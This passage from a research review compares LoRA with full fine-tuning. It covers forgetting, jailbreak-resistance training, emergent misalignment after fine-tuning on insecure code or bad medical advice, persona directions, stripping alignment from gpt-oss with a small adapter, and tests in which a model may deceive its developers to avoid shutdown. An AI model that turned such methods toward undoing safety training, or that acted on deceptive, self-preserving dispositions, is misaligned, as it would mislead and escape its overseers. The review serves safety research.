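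LoRA preserved more of the original abilities in both studies, whether its update was larger or smaller than that of full fine-tuning. The distance the weights move therefore explains forgetting poorly, as Shenfeld and colleagues had also found. In models with 14 billion weights, full fine-tuning on mathematics cut the score on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. With LoRA, the score was 46.7%. Verma attributes the difference to which layers change, arguing that full fine-tuning disturbed the embedding and output layers, where the ability to reason at length supposedly resides. Nobody tested this, although it would be easy to do by freezing those two layers during full fine-tuning.

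### A separate subspace for safety?

Mou and colleagues have a geometric explanation. They trained models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers and measured how often jailbreaks still succeeded. The table gives results for Llama 3.1, where MT-Bench is the two-turn conversation test scored out of ten:

| Training, safety data only | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
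| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 7.43 |
| Example refusals, full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 6.06 |
| Example refusals, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 7.31 |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 6.45% | 11.8% | 7.37 |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.15% | 54.4% | 7.58 |

Training on example refusals with LoRA made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did and barely affected its other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found much the same for reasoning models. With DPO, LoRA affected other abilities less than full fine-tuning did but also improved safety less. In Qwen2.5, DPO cut jailbreak success from 40.1% to 16.0% with full fine-tuning but only to 29.4% with LoRA.

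The models probably kept much of their knowledge despite the collapse on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25% on a test with four choices, so a model at 9.3% must often be giving no valid answer. The researchers read some of the outputs and found that these models frequently refused harmless requests, which may well explain the low scores.

To explain LoRA's advantage, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They concluded that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses, so that the two computations don't interfere.

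A cosine below 0.1 is weak evidence that LoRA updates specifically avoid the strongest original directions, because random directions would overlap with them about as little. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and even the largest of several thousand such values would normally stay below 0.1. The original matrix also uses thousands of directions besides those eight, and the update would have to avoid all of them for the argument about interference to hold. The overlap in full fine-tuning is more surprising, because it suggests that training every weight alters some of the model's most heavily used inputs.

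This geometry also seems to conflict with the work on intruder dimensions, where directions unlike the original ones were a cause of forgetting. That work compared output directions of the tuned matrix, while this study compared input directions of the update. But together they suggest that whether unfamiliar directions are harmful or protective depends on how strong they are and how often ordinary text activates them.

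Activation measurements support LoRA's selectivity more directly. LoRA shifted the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. Three rounds of LoRA safety training, each with new kinds of jailbreak, cut the jailbreak success rate in Llama from 18.3% to 1.5% and left MMLU at 53.7%. Merging adapters for six different tasks had damaged RoBERTa, so successive rounds may do less damage when they all teach the same kind of behaviour.

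### Insecure code and bad medical advice

Tuned models can also differ in ways that tests of newly trained and older skills don't reveal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

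Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether the misalignment depends on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights on the 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. Control models learned to answer the same requests with secure code. Each model then gave 800 answers to eight open questions, none about code. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model found it coherent and scored its alignment below 30 out of 100.

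Over four runs, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. When training started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, the rates were 1.8% for LoRA and 0.06% for full fine-tuning. Counting an earlier run, the effect appeared in four of five instruction-tuned LoRA models and in none of the fully fine-tuned ones.

Openly harmful data gave a very different result. The figures below come from one run of the instruction-tuned model for each combination:

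| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced an average emergent misalignment rate of 19.2% over three runs. The rate was 13.9% with risky financial advice and 6.4% with dangerous advice about extreme sports, averaged over the base and instruction-tuned models. Full fine-tuning is evidently not a general protection against emergent misalignment.

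### Is the contrast real?

The original LoRA and full fine-tuning runs differed in more than the number of trained weights. LoRA ran on a single small machine with the researchers' own training program and a learning rate of 0.00001. Full fine-tuning ran on eight large processors with a standard training program and twice the learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt therefore trained LoRA again on one of those processors, using the same program, optimizer and learning rate as full fine-tuning. LoRA gave 3.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning. They ran this check only once, but the difference is far too large to be sampling noise within that run.

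A more serious problem is that one model, after full fine-tuning on insecure code, answered 702 of the 800 questions with code, though no code was requested. Only 87 answers were coherent prose, and one of those was misaligned. With a lower learning rate, 429 answers were prose and seven of those (1.6%) were misaligned, slightly but significantly more than in the secure-code control. The LoRA model's rate among prose answers was about 6%. So the LoRA model still had the higher misalignment rate when code answers are excluded, but the ratio is closer to four to one than to ten to one, and full fine-tuning may have a small effect of its own.

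Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank of the adapters. The last row uses the same learning rate as the others:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The smallest adapter, rank 1, caused the most misalignment, but the learning rate also mattered. At about a third of this learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while the rank-64 adapter gave 5.1%. At three times this learning rate, rank 1 again gave clearly the most misaligned answers. Higher ranks also fitted the training data better at every learning rate, so the trend reflects how far training had gone as well as rank. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the share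 of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Most of the evidence comes from one model family. A single comparison on Qwen's specialised coding model found a difference in the same direction, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400 for LoRA and one out of 160 for full fine-tuning. In Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, insecure code had only a borderline effect, which leaves little to compare between the two methods. Fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the study didn't report whether training changed every weight.

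### A persona direction

Earlier studies had linked emergent misalignment to a "persona", a pattern of activations typical of a malicious character. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona's direction in the same way as the refusal direction, from the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between this direction and the overall shift in activations that training caused was +0.17 for the rank-1 adapter, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

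The change of sign suggests that full fine-tuning pushes the model away from the persona, but the sign depends on the text used for the measurement. On a separate set of answers, the shift was negative for all the instruction-tuned models, from about −0.03 to −0.08 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Only the order of the methods was the same in both measurements. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona nearly as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so this movement isn't a response to harmful data.

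Some evidence suggests that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers added it to the activations of models never trained on insecure code, 2.8% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But a persona direction built by a different method overlapped only modestly with the one from insecure code. Adding this second direction made models misbehave, but removing it from the medical model didn't reduce misalignment. The persona is therefore better understood as a group of partly related directions than as a single direction.

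### Distance and capacity

A model trained on insecure code can learn to write it as a separate skill, or it can become more malicious in general, which also makes insecure code more likely. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on how far the task is from general malice in the model's representations, and on how much capacity the training method has. For Qwen, insecure code is far from general malice. A small LoRA adapter can't easily encode it as a separate skill, so training strengthens the malicious persona the model already has, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. Bad medical advice is so close to general malice that learning it misaligns the model under either method.

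They tested this by pushing activations along the persona direction and measuring the change in training loss. Before training, the push lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so the push no longer helped. Across the four harmful datasets, steeper slopes after full fine-tuning went with more misaligned answers. That fits the account, though four datasets would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The slope before training was also −0.37 on secure code, so much of the persona's apparent usefulness was unrelated to the code being insecure.

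*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* offers some independent support. In its experiments, LoRA favoured features already common in the pretraining data, whereas full fine-tuning favoured simple ones.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the capacity half of the explanation. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA (0.20 to 0.22 versus 0.16 to 0.17 in the matched comparison), although it supposedly had more capacity to learn the task. At a much lower learning rate, full fine-tuning matched LoRA's loss but still gave only six misaligned answers out of 800, compared with two for the control. The smaller Qwen models should also have been short of capacity, yet low-rank adapters caused little misalignment in them. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona becomes a useful shortcut only in larger models, which is possible but adds an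 assumption just to make the theory fit these results.

The size of the update does not explain the contrast. When the researchers penalised full fine-tuning for moving far from the original weights, the model stopped learning to write insecure code, and at most 1.1% of its answers were misaligned.

Whether a defence against misalignment works may also depend on the training method and the data. Removing the persona direction from the activations during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. But subtracting a persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised them from 19.2% to 28.4%, averaged over three runs. The researchers suspect that training compensated by moving the weights further towards the persona. The experiments differed in data, training method and the exact intervention, so it's unclear which difference reversed the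 effect. Still, a defence tested only with LoRA could backfire elsewhere.

### Misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Drake and Eberstadt's smallest adapters had a precedent in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner and colleagues created small, simple examples of the effect for other researchers to study, including one that used a single rank-1 adapter. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues took a direction from a 14-billion-weight model fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA. They used it to steer the original chat model and removed it from three misaligned models, including two trained separately.

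Full fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment too. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Turner and colleagues showed this in models with up to 14 billion weights, and Soligo and colleagues later showed it in a Qwen and a Gemma model. Those experiments all used openly harmful text, such as bad medical advice. Their results match the medical results above, so insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B remains the exception.

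*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) may help explain why the type of data matters so much. In its LoRA experiments on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, misalignment spread more readily to prompts that asked for the same kind of work than to prompts on the same topic. Training on bad advice affected advice on other subjects more than it affected summaries. Open questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so the eight standard questions may detect the effects of bad medical advice better than those of insecure code. However, both training methods were tested with the same questions, so this can't explain the difference between them.

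Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust these findings are. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The first phase caused emergent misalignment. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it, and the model then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

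Turner and colleagues measured how sharply the adapter's vector turns during training by comparing its positions five steps before and after each point. In their models, the vector turned abruptly around the time misalignment appeared. When Rao and colleagues re-examined this pattern, they found a spike around step 200 of the first phase but none in later phases, so a sudden turn is not a dependable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

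The paper's title overstates its evidence, because its experiments reproduced the basic effect. The results do undermine the idea that the effect appears and disappears abruptly. The experiments trained only adapters, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning is equally sensitive to the length of the answers.

### When LoRA can stand in for full fine-tuning

LoRA is often an adequate substitute for full fine-tuning when measuring how well a model learns its training task. Results from Thinking Machines Lab support this for reinforcement learning and for supervised datasets that fit within the adapter's capacity, provided that each method uses its own best learning rate. LoRA's weaker results with DPO on jailbreaks could reflect the chosen settings, but they show that one can't assume equal performance in preference tuning.

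Side effects carry over less reliably between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods gave similar rates of misalignment after training on bad medical advice but very different rates after training on insecure code, which nobody could have known without training both. LoRA also tends to damage other skills less than full fine-tuning does. A safety test should therefore use the method that developers or customers will use. If a LoRA experiment has to represent full fine-tuning, it needs at least one full run on the same model and data as a check. The two runs should reach similar training losses, and the tests should cover skills the model already had and prompts unrelated to the training data. Single runs are risky even then, since one LoRA model in five stayed aligned while the others did not.

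Findings about a tuned network's internal structure are the hardest to transfer from LoRA to full fine-tuning, because the adapter's design partly determines what researchers find. A rank-1 adapter can only act along one direction, so finding a single direction for misalignment in such a model doesn't show that full fine-tuning would use one. Findings about what survives training are also hard to transfer, because switching off a LoRA adapter restores the original model, while after full fine-tuning researchers have to test which of the original computations remain.

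## What remains of the original model after tuning?

How much of the base model remains in a tuned network depends on how survival is defined. Exact survival, the strictest standard, means that someone can restore the original weights number for number. Approximate survival means that the weights have stayed close enough to their old values to hold most of the information from pretraining, such as facts, skills and memorised text. Behavioural survival means that the network keeps the base model's dispositions, which are tendencies to respond to particular inputs in particular ways, whether or not they are now showing.

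A model's knowledge, dispositions and weights don't necessarily survive together. A tuned model may retain knowledge of many insults but lose any tendency to use them. A new network trained to imitate a base model's answers could acquire that model's dispositions without sharing any of its weights.

### Getting the original weights back

Anyone who still has a LoRA adapter can subtract it from the merged matrix $W'$:

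$$W'-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=W$$

If the developer merges the adapter and then discards it, only the merged matrix $W'$ is left. An entry of 0.53 in $W'$ could be an original 0.50 with an update of 0.03, or an original 0.55 with an update of −0.02. Knowing the adapter's rank isn't enough to identify the original, because subtracting any matrix of that rank from $W'$ gives another possible original. However, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method that recovered original weights almost exactly from several merged LoRA models that shared a base.

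| What the developer kept | Can one restore the original weights? |
|---|---|
| Base model with a detachable adapter | Yes, by switching the adapter off |
| Merged model and the adapter | Yes, apart from rounding |
| One merged model only | No |
| Fully fine-tuned model and a copy of the base | Yes, from the copy |
| Fully fine-tuned model only | No, though most weights are close to the originals |

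A copy of the base model also lets researchers undo part of a full update. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) combines the two sets of weights as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_{\text{base}}+t\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $t$ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. The experiment tested how well models follow an instruction to pick answers at random with given probabilities. In both pairs of models, the tuned behaviour appeared gradually as $t$ rose from 0 to 1, with the answers moving further from the requested probabilities. They moved further still at 1.25.

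Without a copy of the original weights, we have only the tuned weights to approximate them, though the two are often close. *Shadow-FT* (2025) reports that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights differ by less than 2% on average. Most of the original information is therefore probably still there, as Du and colleagues' work on factual knowledge also suggests. But in Altaf's experiment, random noise no larger than a real update destroyed most of a model's ability to solve word problems, so a small difference in weights does not guarantee that the original model's abilities survive.

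### The same weights with a different input

Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons were less active after DPO because their inputs had changed, while their own weights hardly had. A change like that can remove a disposition or merely make it harder to trigger, even if the later weights are completely frozen. Take a network that reads two numbers from a conversation: $x_1$, how hostile the latest message is, and $x_2$, how calm the conversation has been. Its first layer turns these into two signals, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its second layer, which is frozen, computes a score for replying with an insult:

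$$s=\max(0,\;2h_1-2h_2)$$

The network insults the user whenever $s$ is above zero. In the base model, the first layer simply copies its inputs. A hostile message in a fairly calm conversation, $(1,\,0.5)$, gives a score of $2-1=1$, so the reply is an insult. Alignment training then changes only the first layer, and it can stop this insult in at least two ways:

| First layer | $(h_1,h_2)$, calm conversation $(1,\,0.5)$ | Insult score | $(h_1,h_2)$, tense conversation $(1,\,-0.5)$ | Insult score |
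|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: $h=(x_1,\;x_2)$ | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| Hostility added to the calm signal: $h=(x_1,\;x_1+x_2)$ | (1, 1.5) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Hostility replaces the calm signal: $h=(x_1,\;x_1)$ | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The second layer has the same weights in all three networks. If training adds hostility to the calm signal, the old disposition survives but takes a tenser conversation to trigger, so a safety test using only calm conversations would miss it. If hostility replaces the calm signal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal and no prompt can produce an insult. The frozen layer would still produce an insult if a researcher fed it the old signals by hand, or if further training changed the first layer back.

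A frozen layer keeps the same rule for turning inputs into outputs, but a disposition connects prompts to answers, so it depends on the other layers too. Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal survived later tuning but no longer decided the answer, which may be a similar case.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives a striking example of unchanged weights behaving differently. The experiment used a base model from the Olmo 3 family with 7 billion weights and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. One model wrote the opening of each solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model or the other one finished it:

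| Opening written by | Rest written by | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |

The untouched base model did as well as the trained model when the trained model wrote the start of its answer. The base model's weights already held the ability to solve these problems, but it seldom began an answer in a way that used that ability. Here the altered input was text rather than a changed activation, but the later computation depends on its input in either case.

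### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test whether dispositions from pretraining outlast alignment training, researchers need models that were pretrained differently and then aligned in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built such a set by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varying what the text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others were trained on extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations followed by DPO.

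The test described situations in which an AI could gain something by misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. The last column gives results with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The "end only" models were trained on the extra documents in a short additional stage at the end of pretraining.

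| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After post-training | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Well-behaved AI added, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI added, end only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Badly behaved AI added, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added, end only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

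Before post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 35.5 percentage points less often than the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the gap was 21.7 points, or 24.2 with the added instruction, so roughly two thirds of it remained. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, which might have made the test too easy. But the gap was similar on 1,503 textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After post-training and with the instruction, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 31.3% of these questions, and the other model on 7.1%.

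Bad tendencies survived post-training less consistently. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to indifferent before post-training, at 44.7%. Only the models trained late in pretraining on text about badly behaved AI markedly preferred misaligned actions. Post-training reduced the rate for one of them from 73.5% to 45.7%. That is slightly below half, though still 10.8 points above the rate for the ordinary-text model after post-training.

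The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That is possible, but they also saw this model's misalignment fall during the last part of pretraining, while it was still being trained on such documents, and they couldn't explain why. With only one training run per model, it's hard to tell how much of this is chance.

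The alignment training also hardly addressed deception and power-seeking, the behaviour being tested, because its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests. Tice and colleagues measured personality traits such as Machiavellianism with a separate questionnaire, and differences in those traits mostly disappeared after the same post-training. A disposition from pretraining can evidently outlast alignment training that isn't aimed at it, though more targeted training might leave less of it. Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of what a model would do if it could act.

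### Values learned from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build an assistant's values directly into pretraining. They wrote a constitution (a list of values and rules) and inserted short first-person comments based on it into about 10% of the training documents. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others on the same comments only in the final stage. The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training.

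On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the models that had read the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those that had read them late. In smaller models with less pretraining, the gap was only about 4 points. But in Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents added at the very end worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. Those documents described AI systems, while the comments were in the assistant's own voice, so timing may matter more for some kinds of text than for others.

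Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a chosen rule from the constitution, then asked the models questions to which that rule applied. On average over five rules, models trained on the comments from the start still cited the missing rule at 21% of the usual rate, while models never trained on the comments didn't cite it at all. The post-training data couldn't have taught the models to cite these rules, so the tendency must have come from pretraining.

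But a model can also have a disposition that doesn't show in its answers. The advantage on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same values in the same style as the comments, not when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can select which character the assistant takes on but can't install values that pretraining didn't teach. That goes further than their evidence, since they tested small models and only supervised post-training.

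Related work on skills and other post-trained behaviours suggests the same. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing even a little post-training data into pretraining helps a model retain what it learns from that data when it is later fine-tuned on something else.

### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two existing pretrained models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, because pretraining models from scratch is expensive. They fine-tuned each model three times on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which rewording the same facts changes a decision.

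The researchers then checked whether models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. The silhouette score they used runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining mattered more, but even 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, which may account for part of the difference. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much more alike.

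Pretraining left OLMo and T5 with a tendency to develop biases in particular directions, although the models hardly showed these biases before tuning. On one test of whether believable conclusions distort a model's judgement of logical arguments, the pretrained models scored 0.04 and −0.03, where zero means no bias. After their developers' instruction tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction datasets, most of the resulting versions kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model.

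### Tendencies that come from tuning

Other tendencies of tuned models are hard to trace to the base model. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) looks at which whole number a model picks when it can choose freely from 30. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model chose almost evenly, giving its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly even choice. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version chose less evenly. The most likely number differed between models, and the base model's choices didn't predict which number the tuned version would pick most often.

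Sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's opinion, comes partly from the base model and partly from tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds that base models already have a weak internal direction for this family of biases, which alignment tuning strengthens three- to fivefold and partly reorients. In the one model family examined stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate at which misleading cues changed otherwise correct answers, from 5.3% to 57.7%.

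Alignment training can also weaken tendencies that nobody set out to remove. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on how well they predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The base models did better in almost every comparison, and in the Qwen family the gap has grown with each generation. Researchers therefore can't safely infer a base model's behavior from that of its tuned version.

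### Uncovered or newly taught?

The most dramatic claim that a base model's behaviour survives tuning concerns OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained to reason step by step and refuse harmful requests. VentureBeat (2025) reported in August that the researcher Jack Morris had made it behave much like a base model by training a small adapter with 0.3% as many parameters as the model. Morris says he recovered, "with some error", the probabilities the base model gives to possible continuations, but he doesn't claim to have recovered its weights.

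On one reading, the network could still predict ordinary text much as the base model had, and the adapter only had to cancel whatever alignment training had added that was suppressing it. On the other, the adapter taught the model to continue plain text again, using knowledge that alignment had left in place. Both readings imply that a good deal of information survived, but they disagree about whether the base model's tendency to continue plain text did.

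The adapter's size doesn't distinguish between them. Unlike the thirteen parameters that improved Qwen's mathematics, Morris's adapter was large enough to learn a new skill. He trained it on ordinary text, and its roughly 60 million parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold nearly a billion bits. That is enough to learn a good deal about how such text continues.

The model's output doesn't distinguish between them either. The model reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, which suggests that memorised text had survived. It also sometimes still acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt was formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. That may be a remnant of alignment training, but a true base model can do the same, because its pretraining text contains such conversations.

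A better test looks for something that returns after fine-tuning even though the tuning data doesn't contain it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to memorised text and found that fine-tuning on some authors' books led models to reproduce long passages from other books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes the estimates of how much of each book came back, because they count matches as short as five words and the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. But Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised earlier, and that valid recall of a book missing from the tuning data must come from earlier training.

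The corresponding experiment for dispositions needs aligned models whose base versions are available. This rules out gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't release its base model. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to work on Qwen's instruction-tuned models next, and Qwen has published base versions of many of them. The experiment has to compare the restored model with its base on something peculiar to that base, because any two models that predict ordinary text well will agree on most of it.

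Tice and colleagues' models would suit this test because they share an architecture and post-training but differ in the text about AI they were trained on. Two of the models were given such text only at the end of pretraining, one about well-behaved AI and the other about badly behaved AI. As base models, they chose the misaligned action 0.9% and 73.5% of the time, respectively. After post-training, the rates were 15.2% and 45.7%. One could train the same small adapter on each model, using plain text that never mentions AI, until both predicted text about as well as their base versions. If the adapters restore old behaviour, the rates should move back towards 0.9% and 73.5%, since nothing in the new text could make the models differ in this way. If the adapters only improve text prediction, the rates should stay about where post-training left them or move closer together. All measurements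 would need to use the same prompts, because the published figures for base and post-trained models come from slightly different ones.

In a related test, Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models further on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices generally stayed where post-training had left them instead of returning to the base models' rates. This counts against the idea that any further training brings the old dispositions back. But the new data was formatted as conversations with an assistant, so it did not train the models to stop behaving like one.

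## Do suppressed behaviours return under further training?

A behaviour that returns after a little further training may have survived in the network, or it may just be easy to learn. Fast return is evidence of retention only if a comparable model that never had the behaviour learns it more slowly. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, but they did not make this comparison.

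One can express the difference as a ratio of training steps:

$$\text{saving}=\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the number of steps the suppressed model needs to reach a chosen level of the behaviour, and $T_{\text{new}}$ is the number the comparison model needs on the same data. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in the 1880s, when he measured his memory by how much faster he relearned lists of syllables he had forgotten.

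Suppose two models each insult users in 1% of their answers, one because training suppressed the habit and the other because it never had it. Both then train on the same text until they insult users half the time:

| Steps, suppressed model | Steps, model that never had the habit | Saving | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 10 | Much of the old computation survived |
| 40 | 50 | 1.25 | The habit is easy to learn |
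| 80 | 40 | 0.5 | Suppression made the habit harder to learn |

The suppressed model relearns the behaviour equally fast in the first two rows, so an experiment without the comparison model couldn't distinguish those two cases. Both models should start with the same rate of the behaviour, have similar general abilities, and train at their own best learning rates. A small saving in training is also ambiguous, because suppression may leave the old computation in place and add something that hinders its return.

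If a disposition comes from pretraining, the comparison model has to be pretrained on text that doesn't teach it. Few experiments include such a model because pretraining one is expensive.

### A pull towards the larger dataset

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to expect old behaviour to return. They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how much the model could compress the data. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/16 takes four. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a lower rate means a better fit.

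Their theory treats a model as a compressor for three datasets: a large one, $D_1$, for pretraining; a smaller one, $D_2$, for alignment; and a still smaller one, $D_3$, for later fine-tuning. It represents each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts and assumes that a model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. As $D_3$ grows, the fit to the other two datasets changes according to

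$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 20 million tokens of alignment data, $k$ is 100,000, so the fit to the alignment data should change roughly 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one. They call the effect elasticity and conclude that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining distribution.

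The theorem only weakly supports that conclusion. It describes one model fitted to all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. Real training happens in sequence, and the latest data has far more influence than its size suggests. Otherwise, a few thousand alignment examples could hardly change a model trained on trillions of tokens.

The direction of the change is also in doubt. The paper defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher normalised rate means a better fit. In the theorem, both normalised rates rise as $D_3$ grows, but the paper describes this as forgetting.

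Ji and colleagues consider their main theoretical limitation to be the assumption that the probabilities of possible texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. They also treat these probabilities as independent, although they must add up to one. They consider this a good approximation when the tree of possible texts is large. Because of the cost, they didn't test elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

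### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues test for two effects. The first, resistance, means that a model goes back to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. To test for it, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and later copies on answers generated by earlier ones.

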